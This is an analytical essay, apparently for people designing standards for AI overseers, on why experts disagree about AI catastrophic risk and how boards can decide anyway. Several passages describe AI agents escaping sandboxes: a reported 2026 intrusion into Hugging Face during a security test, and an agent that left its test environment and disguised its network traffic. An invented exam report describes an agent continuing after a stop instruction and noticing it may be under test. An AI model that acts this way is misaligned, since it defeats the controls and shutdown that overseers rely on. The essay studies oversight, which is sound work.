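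A third possibility is that people's jobs explain both their familiarity with safety concepts and their level of concern. Safety researchers learn the vocabulary at work, and many presumably chose the work because they were already worried. Field's sample contained very few of them, apparently seven, since their average ratings of the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, allowing for rounding. But in a sample this small, seven people with extreme answers can strongly affect a correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated an average rating of 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. Suppose they scored 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence, everyone else averaged 1.1, and familiarity was unrelated to concern among everyone else. The correlation across the whole sample would still be about −0.2. Most of these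 safety researchers had also taken part in the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better suited to finding a cause. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. If people are sceptical because they haven't heard the arguments, the warnings should have raised their concern more than the article did. Concern rose slightly, but Field found no significant effect. This counts only a little against the ignorance account, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and people learn little from five minutes with an excerpt.

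Some respondents may also have known the idea of instrumental convergence but not the term. Self-preservation is the standard example, and 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives of this kind. At least one in seven must therefore have held the idea while barely knowing the term. Others had evidently followed the argument and were unconvinced. One wrote that the text they had read extrapolated naively from a graph, and another that it offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

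### Are AI experts also experts on AI safety?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, sees no reason to give AI researchers' doubts special weight. In a passage that Field quotes, he argues that most AI researchers specialize in one branch, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts in other branches, such as AI safety. He compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily cybersecurity experts.

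He is right that expertise in one branch doesn't automatically carry over to another, and Field's figures fit his claim. But by the same reasoning, designing neural networks no more qualifies Hinton to affirm the risk of extinction than it qualifies LeCun to dismiss it.

Sceptics can answer that cybersecurity is a poor comparison. People who defend computer networks learn from break-ins, and their clients find out when they are wrong. No one has observed a system far more capable than people at everything, so those who study how one would behave must rely heavily on argument. A sceptic in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project objected to risk assessments that rest on thought experiments. Another complained that worried researchers spend too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". On this view, fluency in the safety literature mostly reflects time spent in a silo. The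 objection to thought experiments has lost some force since 2023, because safety researchers now have real incidents to study, but it still applies to claims about systems that don't exist.

A sceptic could also use Field's survey to argue the reverse, that the concerned are worried because they don't understand how working systems are built. The safety researchers knew some of the harder machine-learning concepts less well than other respondents, such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling dependencies among many variables. That would be a bad argument, because Hinton and Bengio are among the concerned and built much of modern AI, but it rests on a correlation of the same kind as Field's.

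### Eight weeks of argument

A better way to test whether ignorance explains the disagreement is to have the two sides teach each other and see whether they converge. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results, which also appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

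The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and only two were experts in a relevant field. All the sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. To find them, the institute started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and looked for people who could present the worried view clearly. They were therefore good advocates from a fairly close network, and other worried researchers might have argued differently or been easier to persuade.

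The sceptics got most of the teaching. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, along with other material that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

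The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
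| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics had little to do with even the modest fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

The sides also disagreed about an outcome less extreme than the definition's very high bar. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive.

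### Did they understand each other?

At the end, participants wrote down the best arguments for each side. The two groups' lists largely matched. Both gave the difficulty of killing everybody and the lack of empirical evidence as arguments for low risk, and the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be incautious as arguments for high risk.

The sceptics' account of the concerned position left out at least one argument, that survival would require many things to go right. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the project noticed that this argument came first on the concerned group's list. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant making it, so it may not have been prominent in the discussions, but it bears directly on the sceptics' favourite argument.

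The sceptics held that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If it takes six steps, each with a 50% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance of extinction is about 1.6%. But if survival takes five successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is about 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. Both calculations are correct. The results differ because the first assumes that extinction requires a chain of events, while the second assumes that survival does. A person could pass any test of probability and still be unable to determine which assumption is right.

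Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach. This is hard to refute. But an examination for directors could hardly require more study than these sceptics did, and their views barely changed.

Small shifts are common when opponents collaborate, too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated". Several said they had learned when their opponent's theory held and when their own did.

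### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning the questions whose answers they expected to change each side's estimate of the risk the most. The answers were usually due by 2030 and could either narrow or widen the gap between the sides. Participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the institute collected forecasts on the most promising.

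One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

That is a disappointing result, though some of it follows from the mathematics. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A sceptic at 0.1% therefore can't consistently give herself more than a 10% chance of ever moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. People who are nearly certain will expect to stay that way. The calculation describes what participants expected to learn, and an unexpected event could move them much further.

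The two sides also wanted different evidence. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see whether AI would help create lethal technologies or seek power in harmful ways. Both sides said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. This may be sensible, because peers usually change their minds for a reason, but two groups who trust different people can then keep disagreeing for a long time.

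### Deeper differences

The sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both expected AI to surpass people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (sceptics gave this a 90% chance, the concerned 88%). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would lead to extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery.

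The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement partly to outlooks that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

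Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One suspected the concerned of special pleading, unless they also trust long arguments on other subjects. Another thought the concerned had to rely on such arguments, because anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects more of the same can point to history. A third accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. All three have a point, and reading more AI safety literature would not show which of them is right. The institute wants to find out whether people who trust theoretical arguments forecast better or worse than others. If one habit clearly did better, a competence standard would have grounds to prefer it, but until then, preferring either would mean taking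 a side in the dispute.

Most of the sceptics in the project were forecasters, so it is limited evidence about disputes between AI researchers. It does show that informed people can still disagree after hearing the arguments explained at length.

### Facts, forecasts and causes

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for the same dividing lines in what people say in public. They used three language models to break down conversations on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into conclusions and premises. The latest version of the paper covers episodes up to March 2026. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and marked where the two were incompatible.

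Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the basic disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the disagreements. Claims about current facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Value judgements also made up a smaller share of the disagreements than of the premises.

LeCun and Yampolskiy, who appeared on separate episodes, are a good example. LeCun argued that superintelligence will emerge gradually and that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to filter out manipulative AI much as spam filters catch junk mail. Yampolskiy compared permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine, since somebody would have to write the most complex software ever made and keep it free of bugs for a century or more. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities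 will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure, and neither could settle this by telling the other a fact he had missed.

This supports the judgement account, but less firmly than it might seem. A causal claim can reflect ignorance. Some of the optimists argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it harmful, because people design it and it does not evolve. The idea of instrumental convergence challenges this claim. A guest who had never heard of the idea and one who had studied and rejected it could both make this argument, and Koçak and colleagues would count the same causal disagreement for both. Podcast guests are also not a sample of experts. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but their check did not cover the later classification of disagreements.

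### What happens when newcomers hear the arguments

People new to the subject do change their minds. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on his and Yudkowsky's book. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and answered questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the results for the 89 people who answered both times.

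| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Estimate of the risk rose | Estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The last row represents two people, and a shift that small could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The rest of the table shows much more clearly that the less people knew, the more often an hour with Soares raised their estimate.

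This could support the ignorance account, since people became more concerned after hearing the arguments. But newcomers are also easier to persuade of things that aren't true. To separate learning from persuasion, someone would have to give a similar audience an hour with LeCun and see whether their estimates fell. The speaker at Harvard was also one of the best-known advocates of the worried view and a co-author of the study, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him.

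Before the event, familiarity was not significantly linked to how high people rated the risk. This differs from Field's finding, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it probably included few well-read sceptics. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale over the hour, the largest rise of any group.

Newly appointed directors will often be newcomers too. If a training course gives them only one side's case, many will probably adopt it and feel that they have learned something. The examiners will then find that trained candidates tend to agree with the syllabus, which would look like evidence that knowledge produces concern (or scepticism, if the course taught that side).

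### Ignorance that study can't cure

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, attributes everyone's uncertainty about AI risk mainly to ignorance, whereas both accounts assume that somebody has the knowledge. It recommends that policymakers discussing AI risks also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

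Two experts can give the same percentage for different reasons. One sceptic may say 1% because she has good evidence that safeguards will hold. Another may say 1% because he has seen no good evidence of danger, though he has none of safety either. Despite their different estimates, the second sceptic has much in common with a worried colleague who says 20% on equally thin evidence. Both are mostly guessing, and they differ in what they assume when they don't know. More reading would help them only if the literature contained the missing evidence, and it largely lacks evidence about how systems that nobody has built would behave.

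### One break-in, several readings

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave all the experts the same new evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, summarised OpenAI's first account of it in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*. According to Marcus, OpenAI had switched off its usual guardrails and set its systems a computer security test. The systems went looking for the answers on Hugging Face and got in through a previously unknown flaw. Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected the intrusion.

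LeCun put the break-in down to bad engineering, and Hinton took it as a warning.

Marcus accepted much of LeCun's description but reached a conclusion closer to Hinton's. He thought the systems were following instructions and had formed no goal of their own, and he noted that AI companies like "playing the doom card". But he pointed out that every guardrail so far has proved permeable. He expected more such incidents, called this one a "wake up call" and wanted developers to slow down or pause.

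Other commentators disagreed about the vocabulary. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a very popular account in which "secret AI civilizations" rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, reported with approval that the neuroscientist Anil Seth had called it dangerously misleading. Yet Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, and saw this as a reason to make testing and sandboxes much better. The journalist Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, went further and rejected the word "hacking". In his view, OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, the agents had followed a logical path to an outside server, and commentators had panicked because they believed the industry's own stories about its power.

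Some of these people may have known more of the technical detail than others, and Higgins was writing three months after the event. But that would not explain the split between LeCun and Hinton, who seem to accept the same facts. The sceptics in the 2023 project had said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would shift their views, which suggests that such evidence would narrow the gap. But Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that if an AI resisted being shut down, people who already expected AI to be dangerous would picture it defying a government, while others would picture an event that met the definition only on a technicality.

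Later events may support one reading over the other. If developers build much better sandboxes and more capable agents still get out, bad engineering will be a less convincing explanation. If the escapes stop, LeCun will have a strong case, although Hinton could still argue that the sandboxes have not yet held an agent cleverer than the people who built them.

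## Does an overseer's work depend on which experts are right?

A director who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is right about the July break-in can still do much of her job. In the case of the agent that left its test environment in 3 of 200 runs, she can check whether the engineers ran the tests they had promised, whether they reported the escapes to the right people, and whether the new filter works. But she also has to vote on the release, and her vote may depend on how great she thinks the danger is.

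### Checks that both sides can make

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large developer of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. A director can compare the framework with the test log and find a missing test without having an opinion about superintelligence.

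The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, works in a similar way. Companies that sign it agree to make their board or another independent body responsible for overseeing how they manage risk. They also accept deadlines for reporting serious incidents: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A director mostly needs to compare dates to check whether a company met these deadlines.

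Specialists in quite different harms think an overseer's work is useful. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts, in fields from AI safety to discrimination, on 27 ways to reduce risk. The three that stood out were sharing reports of safety incidents, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. But most of these experts presumably work on some kind of harm, so their answers may not reflect the views of people who think AI risk already gets too much attention.

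Even a duty to report can depend on a disputed judgement. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and the escaped agent hurt nobody. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Suppose the logs show that the agent disguised its network traffic. A concerned director may see a materially increased risk, while a sceptical one sees a bug that the engineers have since fixed. They could then disagree about whether the company had to report the incident, even if they agreed on what the agent did.

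### Which harms count

Legislators have settled part of the dispute by listing the harms a developer must consider. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

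The figure of 50 was a political choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Both figures are so far below extinction that a sceptic can take the definition seriously. Someone who sees no chance of human extinction may still find it foreseeable that an agent will escape a badly built sandbox and do a billion dollars in damage.

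The Californian law's definition does not specify how probable the harm must be. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compares that law with a version of New York's RAISE Act that set a narrower standard, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a court read "probable" as more likely than not, even a 20% risk would not meet the New York standard.

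The EU's code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of each risk themselves, in numbers or in words such as "moderate". They also decide what level of risk is acceptable, add a safety margin, and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must justify that judgement to the EU's AI Office and describe the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

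Neither the European code nor SB 53 is completely neutral. Both require companies to study loss of control, which some sceptics would leave out. The code also invokes the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, while SB 53 records only that "there is concern" about such risks. But a sceptic can comply with either text by examining the risk honestly and concluding that it is small.

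Companies can go further and decide in advance what would stop a release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve developers. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and nine include conditions for halting a deployment. An overseer can check whether a model has crossed such a threshold without estimating the danger herself. The next step is often less clear. OpenAI's policy, which METR quotes, bars releasing a model with "High" capabilities until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", so someone still has to judge what is sufficient.

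### When is a delay worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows when that decision depends on which experts are right. Let p be the probability that the release leads to a catastrophe, r the share of that risk which a delay would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the delay, in the same units as L. A delay reduces the expected loss by p × r × L, so it is worth its cost if

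p × r × L > C, which is the same as p > C/(rL).

The threshold, p\*, is therefore C/(rL). Suppose one director puts p at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%. (These are the final medians of the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, used here only as illustrations.) Both think a delay would remove a tenth of the risk, so r = 0.1.

| Cost of delay as a share of the loss (C/L) | Threshold (p\*) | Director at 0.12% | Director at 20% |
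|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.01% | Delays | Delays |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | Releases | Delays |
| 1/20 | 50% | Releases | Releases |

The two directors vote differently only when the delay costs between about 1/8,300 and 1/50 of the loss. Outside that range, the board can decide without settling who is right about p.

The top row of the table illustrates a common argument for caution. A needless delay costs a company some sales, but a reckless release could do vastly more harm, so it makes sense to delay even if catastrophe is improbable. This argument can persuade a sceptic because it doesn't require a high p, but it also justifies too many delays. Suppose L is the death of all 8 billion people, and the directors count C in lives too. The director at 0.12% should then accept any delay that causes fewer than 960,000 deaths (0.0012 × 0.1 × 8 billion). Hardly any delay to a software product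 would cause that many, so she would have to delay practically every release for which r is a tenth.

### What the example leaves out

Sceptics need not accept this conclusion, mainly because the 0.12% estimate covers all AI until 2100, not a single release. If this release accounts for one ten-thousandth of the total risk, the sceptical director should accept a delay that causes up to 96 deaths, and the concerned one a delay that causes up to 16,000. They now disagree about delays that cause fewer deaths, but their limits are still 167 times apart. Some real decisions could fall between those limits, because delaying a model that helps doctors could plausibly cause hundreds of deaths.

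The example also assumes that the directors agree on r. A director who expects disaster from any superhuman system may think a month's delay would achieve almost nothing. If she puts p at 20% and r at 0.3%, she expects the delay to reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.06 percentage points. A sceptic who puts p at 0.12% and thinks the delay would halve the risk expects the same reduction, so if they agree about C and L, they should vote the same way. r could also be negative if the delay lets a less careful rival take the lead.

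Shareholders bear much of the cost of a delay (C), but everyone would suffer the loss from a catastrophe (L). If a director counts only what her company could lose, and the company is worth $1 trillion, a delay that costs $1 billion has a C/L of 1/1,000, the row where the directors disagree. If she counts everyone's lives, C/L is far smaller. Her vote may therefore depend more on whose losses she thinks she should count than on her estimate of p.

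Finally, a release carries risks smaller than extinction, and the two sides may disagree much less about these. Suppose both directors think there is a 2% chance that the agent will cause a $1 billion cyberattack, and that three weeks' work on the filter would halve that chance. Each should then be willing to spend up to $10 million on the work, whatever she thinks about extinction.

### How much evidence is enough?

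The consequences of error also affect some of the checks that seemed independent of the dispute. The philosopher Richard Rudner explained why in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people reasonably want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

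For example, with the agent's filter, it would take about 200 clean runs to bring the chance of missing an unfixed fault below 5%, about 305 to bring it below 1%, and about 460 to bring it below 0.1%. The two directors could accept these figures and still disagree about when to stop testing. A director who thinks another escape would be a nuisance may be satisfied with 200 runs, while one who thinks it could end in disaster will want 460 or more. So a yes or no answer to the seemingly neutral question "Was the fault fixed?" depends partly on how dangerous the fault is.

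In 1956 another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that a batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for animals, so no single level of evidence could suit every use. On this view, the engineers should report how likely it is that the fault remains, and the board should decide whether that risk is acceptable.

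Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted a claim about what the probability is. Jeffrey could answer that being 95% confident of something is different from accepting that one is 95% confident. But Heather Douglas found a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which is that scientists make such choices long before they calculate any probability. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and a mistake would either endanger the public or burden industry, depending on its direction.

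Engineers face the same choice if an agent probes the filter for an hour but doesn't get through. An outside evaluator can handle this fairly well by counting the borderline runs both ways, publishing both totals and leaving the decision to the board. An evaluator can therefore stay out of the dispute more easily than a director, who has to vote.

### Are the probabilities worth using?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain why they would not base policy on estimates of p. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction from AI. Scientists can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has recorded such an impact, because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. No comparable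 theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ enormously.

A good track record doesn't help much either, because ordinary forecasts hardly test how well people judge very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Yet with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored better.

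They conclude that governments can't use such forecasts to justify burdensome restrictions, because a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They accept that the forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A director may therefore use p when she votes, but the argument would count against a state writing a particular estimate of p into the qualifications for her job.

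*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they can be used to track who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to forecast what AI will be able to do next year, and Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such forecasts, but it does not answer their point about rare events.

A harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that a board has to act even if nobody can estimate p. If it releases the agent in the middle row of the table, it acts as though p were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of this when the forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates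 and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander agreed but thought the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

### Belief and plausibility

The CSET brief that recommends asking about the evidence for and against a catastrophe, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), also offers a way to quantify both. "Belief" measures the evidence for an outcome, and "plausibility" is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it from 1. In the brief's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are certainly blank. If you had to guess the probability, you might choose 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

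Lohn shows that two people who give very different probabilities of catastrophe can have the same belief. He calculates the probability as the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, for and against. The table below applies this formula to the two directors, using invented figures for how they divide what they know.

| Director's estimate of p | Evidence for catastrophe (belief) | Evidence against | Unknown | Plausibility |
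|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 49.94% | 50% | 50.06% |
| 20% | 0.06% | 0.24% | 99.7% | 99.76% |

These directors see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but they disagree about how much evidence there is that it won't. They could therefore ask what evidence shows that the safeguards work, and further tests might help. Real experts may also disagree about how much evidence there is that a catastrophe will happen. Lohn expects that the sceptics and the concerned in the forecasting project did, judging by the reasons they gave.

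After splitting the probability into belief and plausibility, the directors still have to choose which one to compare with the threshold. In the middle row of the earlier table, where the threshold is 1%, both would release the agent if they used belief and delay if they used plausibility. They would probably disagree about which to use. Sceptics have reason to resist plausibility, because ignorance alone can make it very high. Lohn himself notes that "alarmingly large" figures of this kind may motivate more aggressive policy.

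The method also requires care when a board has several advisers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both regard the remaining 85% and 80% as unknown, their combined belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for a catastrophe and neither has any against it. If both regard the remainder as evidence of safety, a standard rule for combining them gives about 4%. A director who hears only the two percentages can't know which result applies, so she should ask the experts whether the remainder is unknown or evidence of safety.

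### Choosing an action that works under both estimates

The directors can use robust decision-making without agreeing on p. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed the approach for long-term policy, where experts often can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails badly, and try to improve it. They aim for an option that does reasonably well across these futures, even if another would do better in the one that seems most likely.

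Options can be compared by regret, which is how much worse an option does than the best one available. In the middle row again, suppose the delay causes a loss of 1 unit and the catastrophe a loss of 1,000. If p is 0.12%, delaying prevents an expected loss of 0.12 units, so the regret from delaying is 0.88. If p is 20%, delaying prevents an expected loss of 20 units, so the regret from releasing is 19. A board that wants to minimize its largest possible regret will therefore delay.

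The sceptical director might fairly object that the result depends on the 20% estimate. If the board took 1.5% as the highest reasonable estimate, the loss from releasing wrongly would be only 0.5 units, and the same rule would favour release. Whoever decides which estimates are reasonable can therefore decide the result, and much of the expert disagreement about catastrophic risk is over which estimates are reasonable.

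The approach is more useful when it leads the board to a new option. Suppose the company first gives the agent to a few vetted customers while the engineers keep testing. The European code lists this kind of staged access as an example of a safety measure. If it removes half as much risk as a full delay and costs a twentieth as much, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.1%, and both directors should prefer staged access to an unrestricted release. The concerned director would still rather have the full delay, which she expects to save 19 units after its cost, compared with about 10 for staged access. But both directors can now support staged access as a minimum without changing their estimates of p.

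A staged release works partly because the company can withdraw the agent if something goes wrong. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a copy. The company could sell access for a year first and learn from any incidents, but if none occur, the directors may still disagree about p when they vote on whether to publish the weights.

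## Can a standard test how people reason instead of what they conclude?

A reasoning-based standard scores how a person handles evidence and argument, not the conclusion they reach. When a director votes on whether to publish a model's weights, for example, an examiner can't mark the vote right or wrong, because nobody will know the true value of p in time. But he can check whether she noticed that the engineers tested an older version of the model, and whether she can explain why a colleague would vote the other way.

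A test of reasoning suits overseers, who spend most of their time looking for errors in other people's reports, because the concerned and the sceptics need the same skills for that work. Such a standard should also last longer. If a body certifies people for holding a particular view of catastrophic risk and the evidence then turns against that view, it has certified the wrong people. Those who passed for following the evidence ought to change their minds without being told. Hinton and LeCun, who disagree about the risk, could also both take the exam without pretending to believe anything they don't. American courts try to do something similar when they examine an expert witness's method rather than his conclusions.

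### What an examiner could score

A standard could score whether a candidate can state the opposing view in a way its holders accept. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a demanding version of this on Econlib (2011), during an argument with fellow economist Paul Krugman about which side understands the other better. He called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Noahpinion's *Against ideological Turing test* (2014) quotes the procedure. Caplan, a libertarian, joins five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers question them for an hour and vote on who isn't really a liberal. Krugman then does the same among five libertarians.

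An examining body could run this test in writing. A sceptical candidate writes a page on why AI might escape human control, and twelve concerned judges try to pick out her page when it is mixed with five by people who believe the argument. If the judges can't tell the pages apart and guess independently, each has a one in six chance of picking hers, so she should expect two votes. She would get five or more only about 4% of the time, so a body that failed candidates with five or more votes would seldom fail anyone whose page was as convincing as the believers' pages. The judges must not know who wrote each page. When people tried the test on Econlib under their own names, a reader objected that everyone knew their politics and would judge them accordingly.

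However, passing for a believer takes the right vocabulary as well as understanding. People on the same side also differ. Hinton and Yudkowsky would not write the same page, and a judge who thinks like Jordan might reject a page that LeCun would endorse. For a director, it is probably enough if people on the other side read her summary and call it fair.

Caplan wanted to use the test's results as evidence about who is right. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, each side could summarise most of the other's arguments but still rejected them, so Caplan's rule would count against both positions. An examiner should use the test only to find out what the candidate understands.

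Candidates could also name evidence that would change their minds. Scoring them by how far they say they would move would be unfair, because the size of the move depends on where they start. Suppose two candidates agree that some test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds of a catastrophe by ten. A candidate who starts at 0.12% moves to about 1.2%, and one who starts at 20% moves to about 71%. They have given the evidence the same weight, yet one has moved by about one percentage point and the other by 51. The examiner should instead mark the tenfold ratio and the reasons for it.

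### An exam case

Two more skills, separating fact from assumption and noticing gaps in a safety report, are easiest to show with an example. Suppose candidates receive this invented report:

> *Evaluation of a coding agent, for the board*
>
> The agent will repair faults in customers' software, and an engineer at the customer will approve each change before it takes effect. To check for sabotage, our reviewers read the agent's solutions to 120 of the 400 tasks it completed and found no deliberate faults. We also told the agent to stop partway through 60 runs, and in 2 of them it carried on because it misread the message. In 18 of the 60 runs, the agent's working notes mentioned that it might be in a test. We conclude that the agent does not resist being stopped, and we recommend release.

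Candidates have to say what the team established and what it assumed, list what is missing, and give the best case for the vote they oppose. They then have to vote and say what would change their vote.

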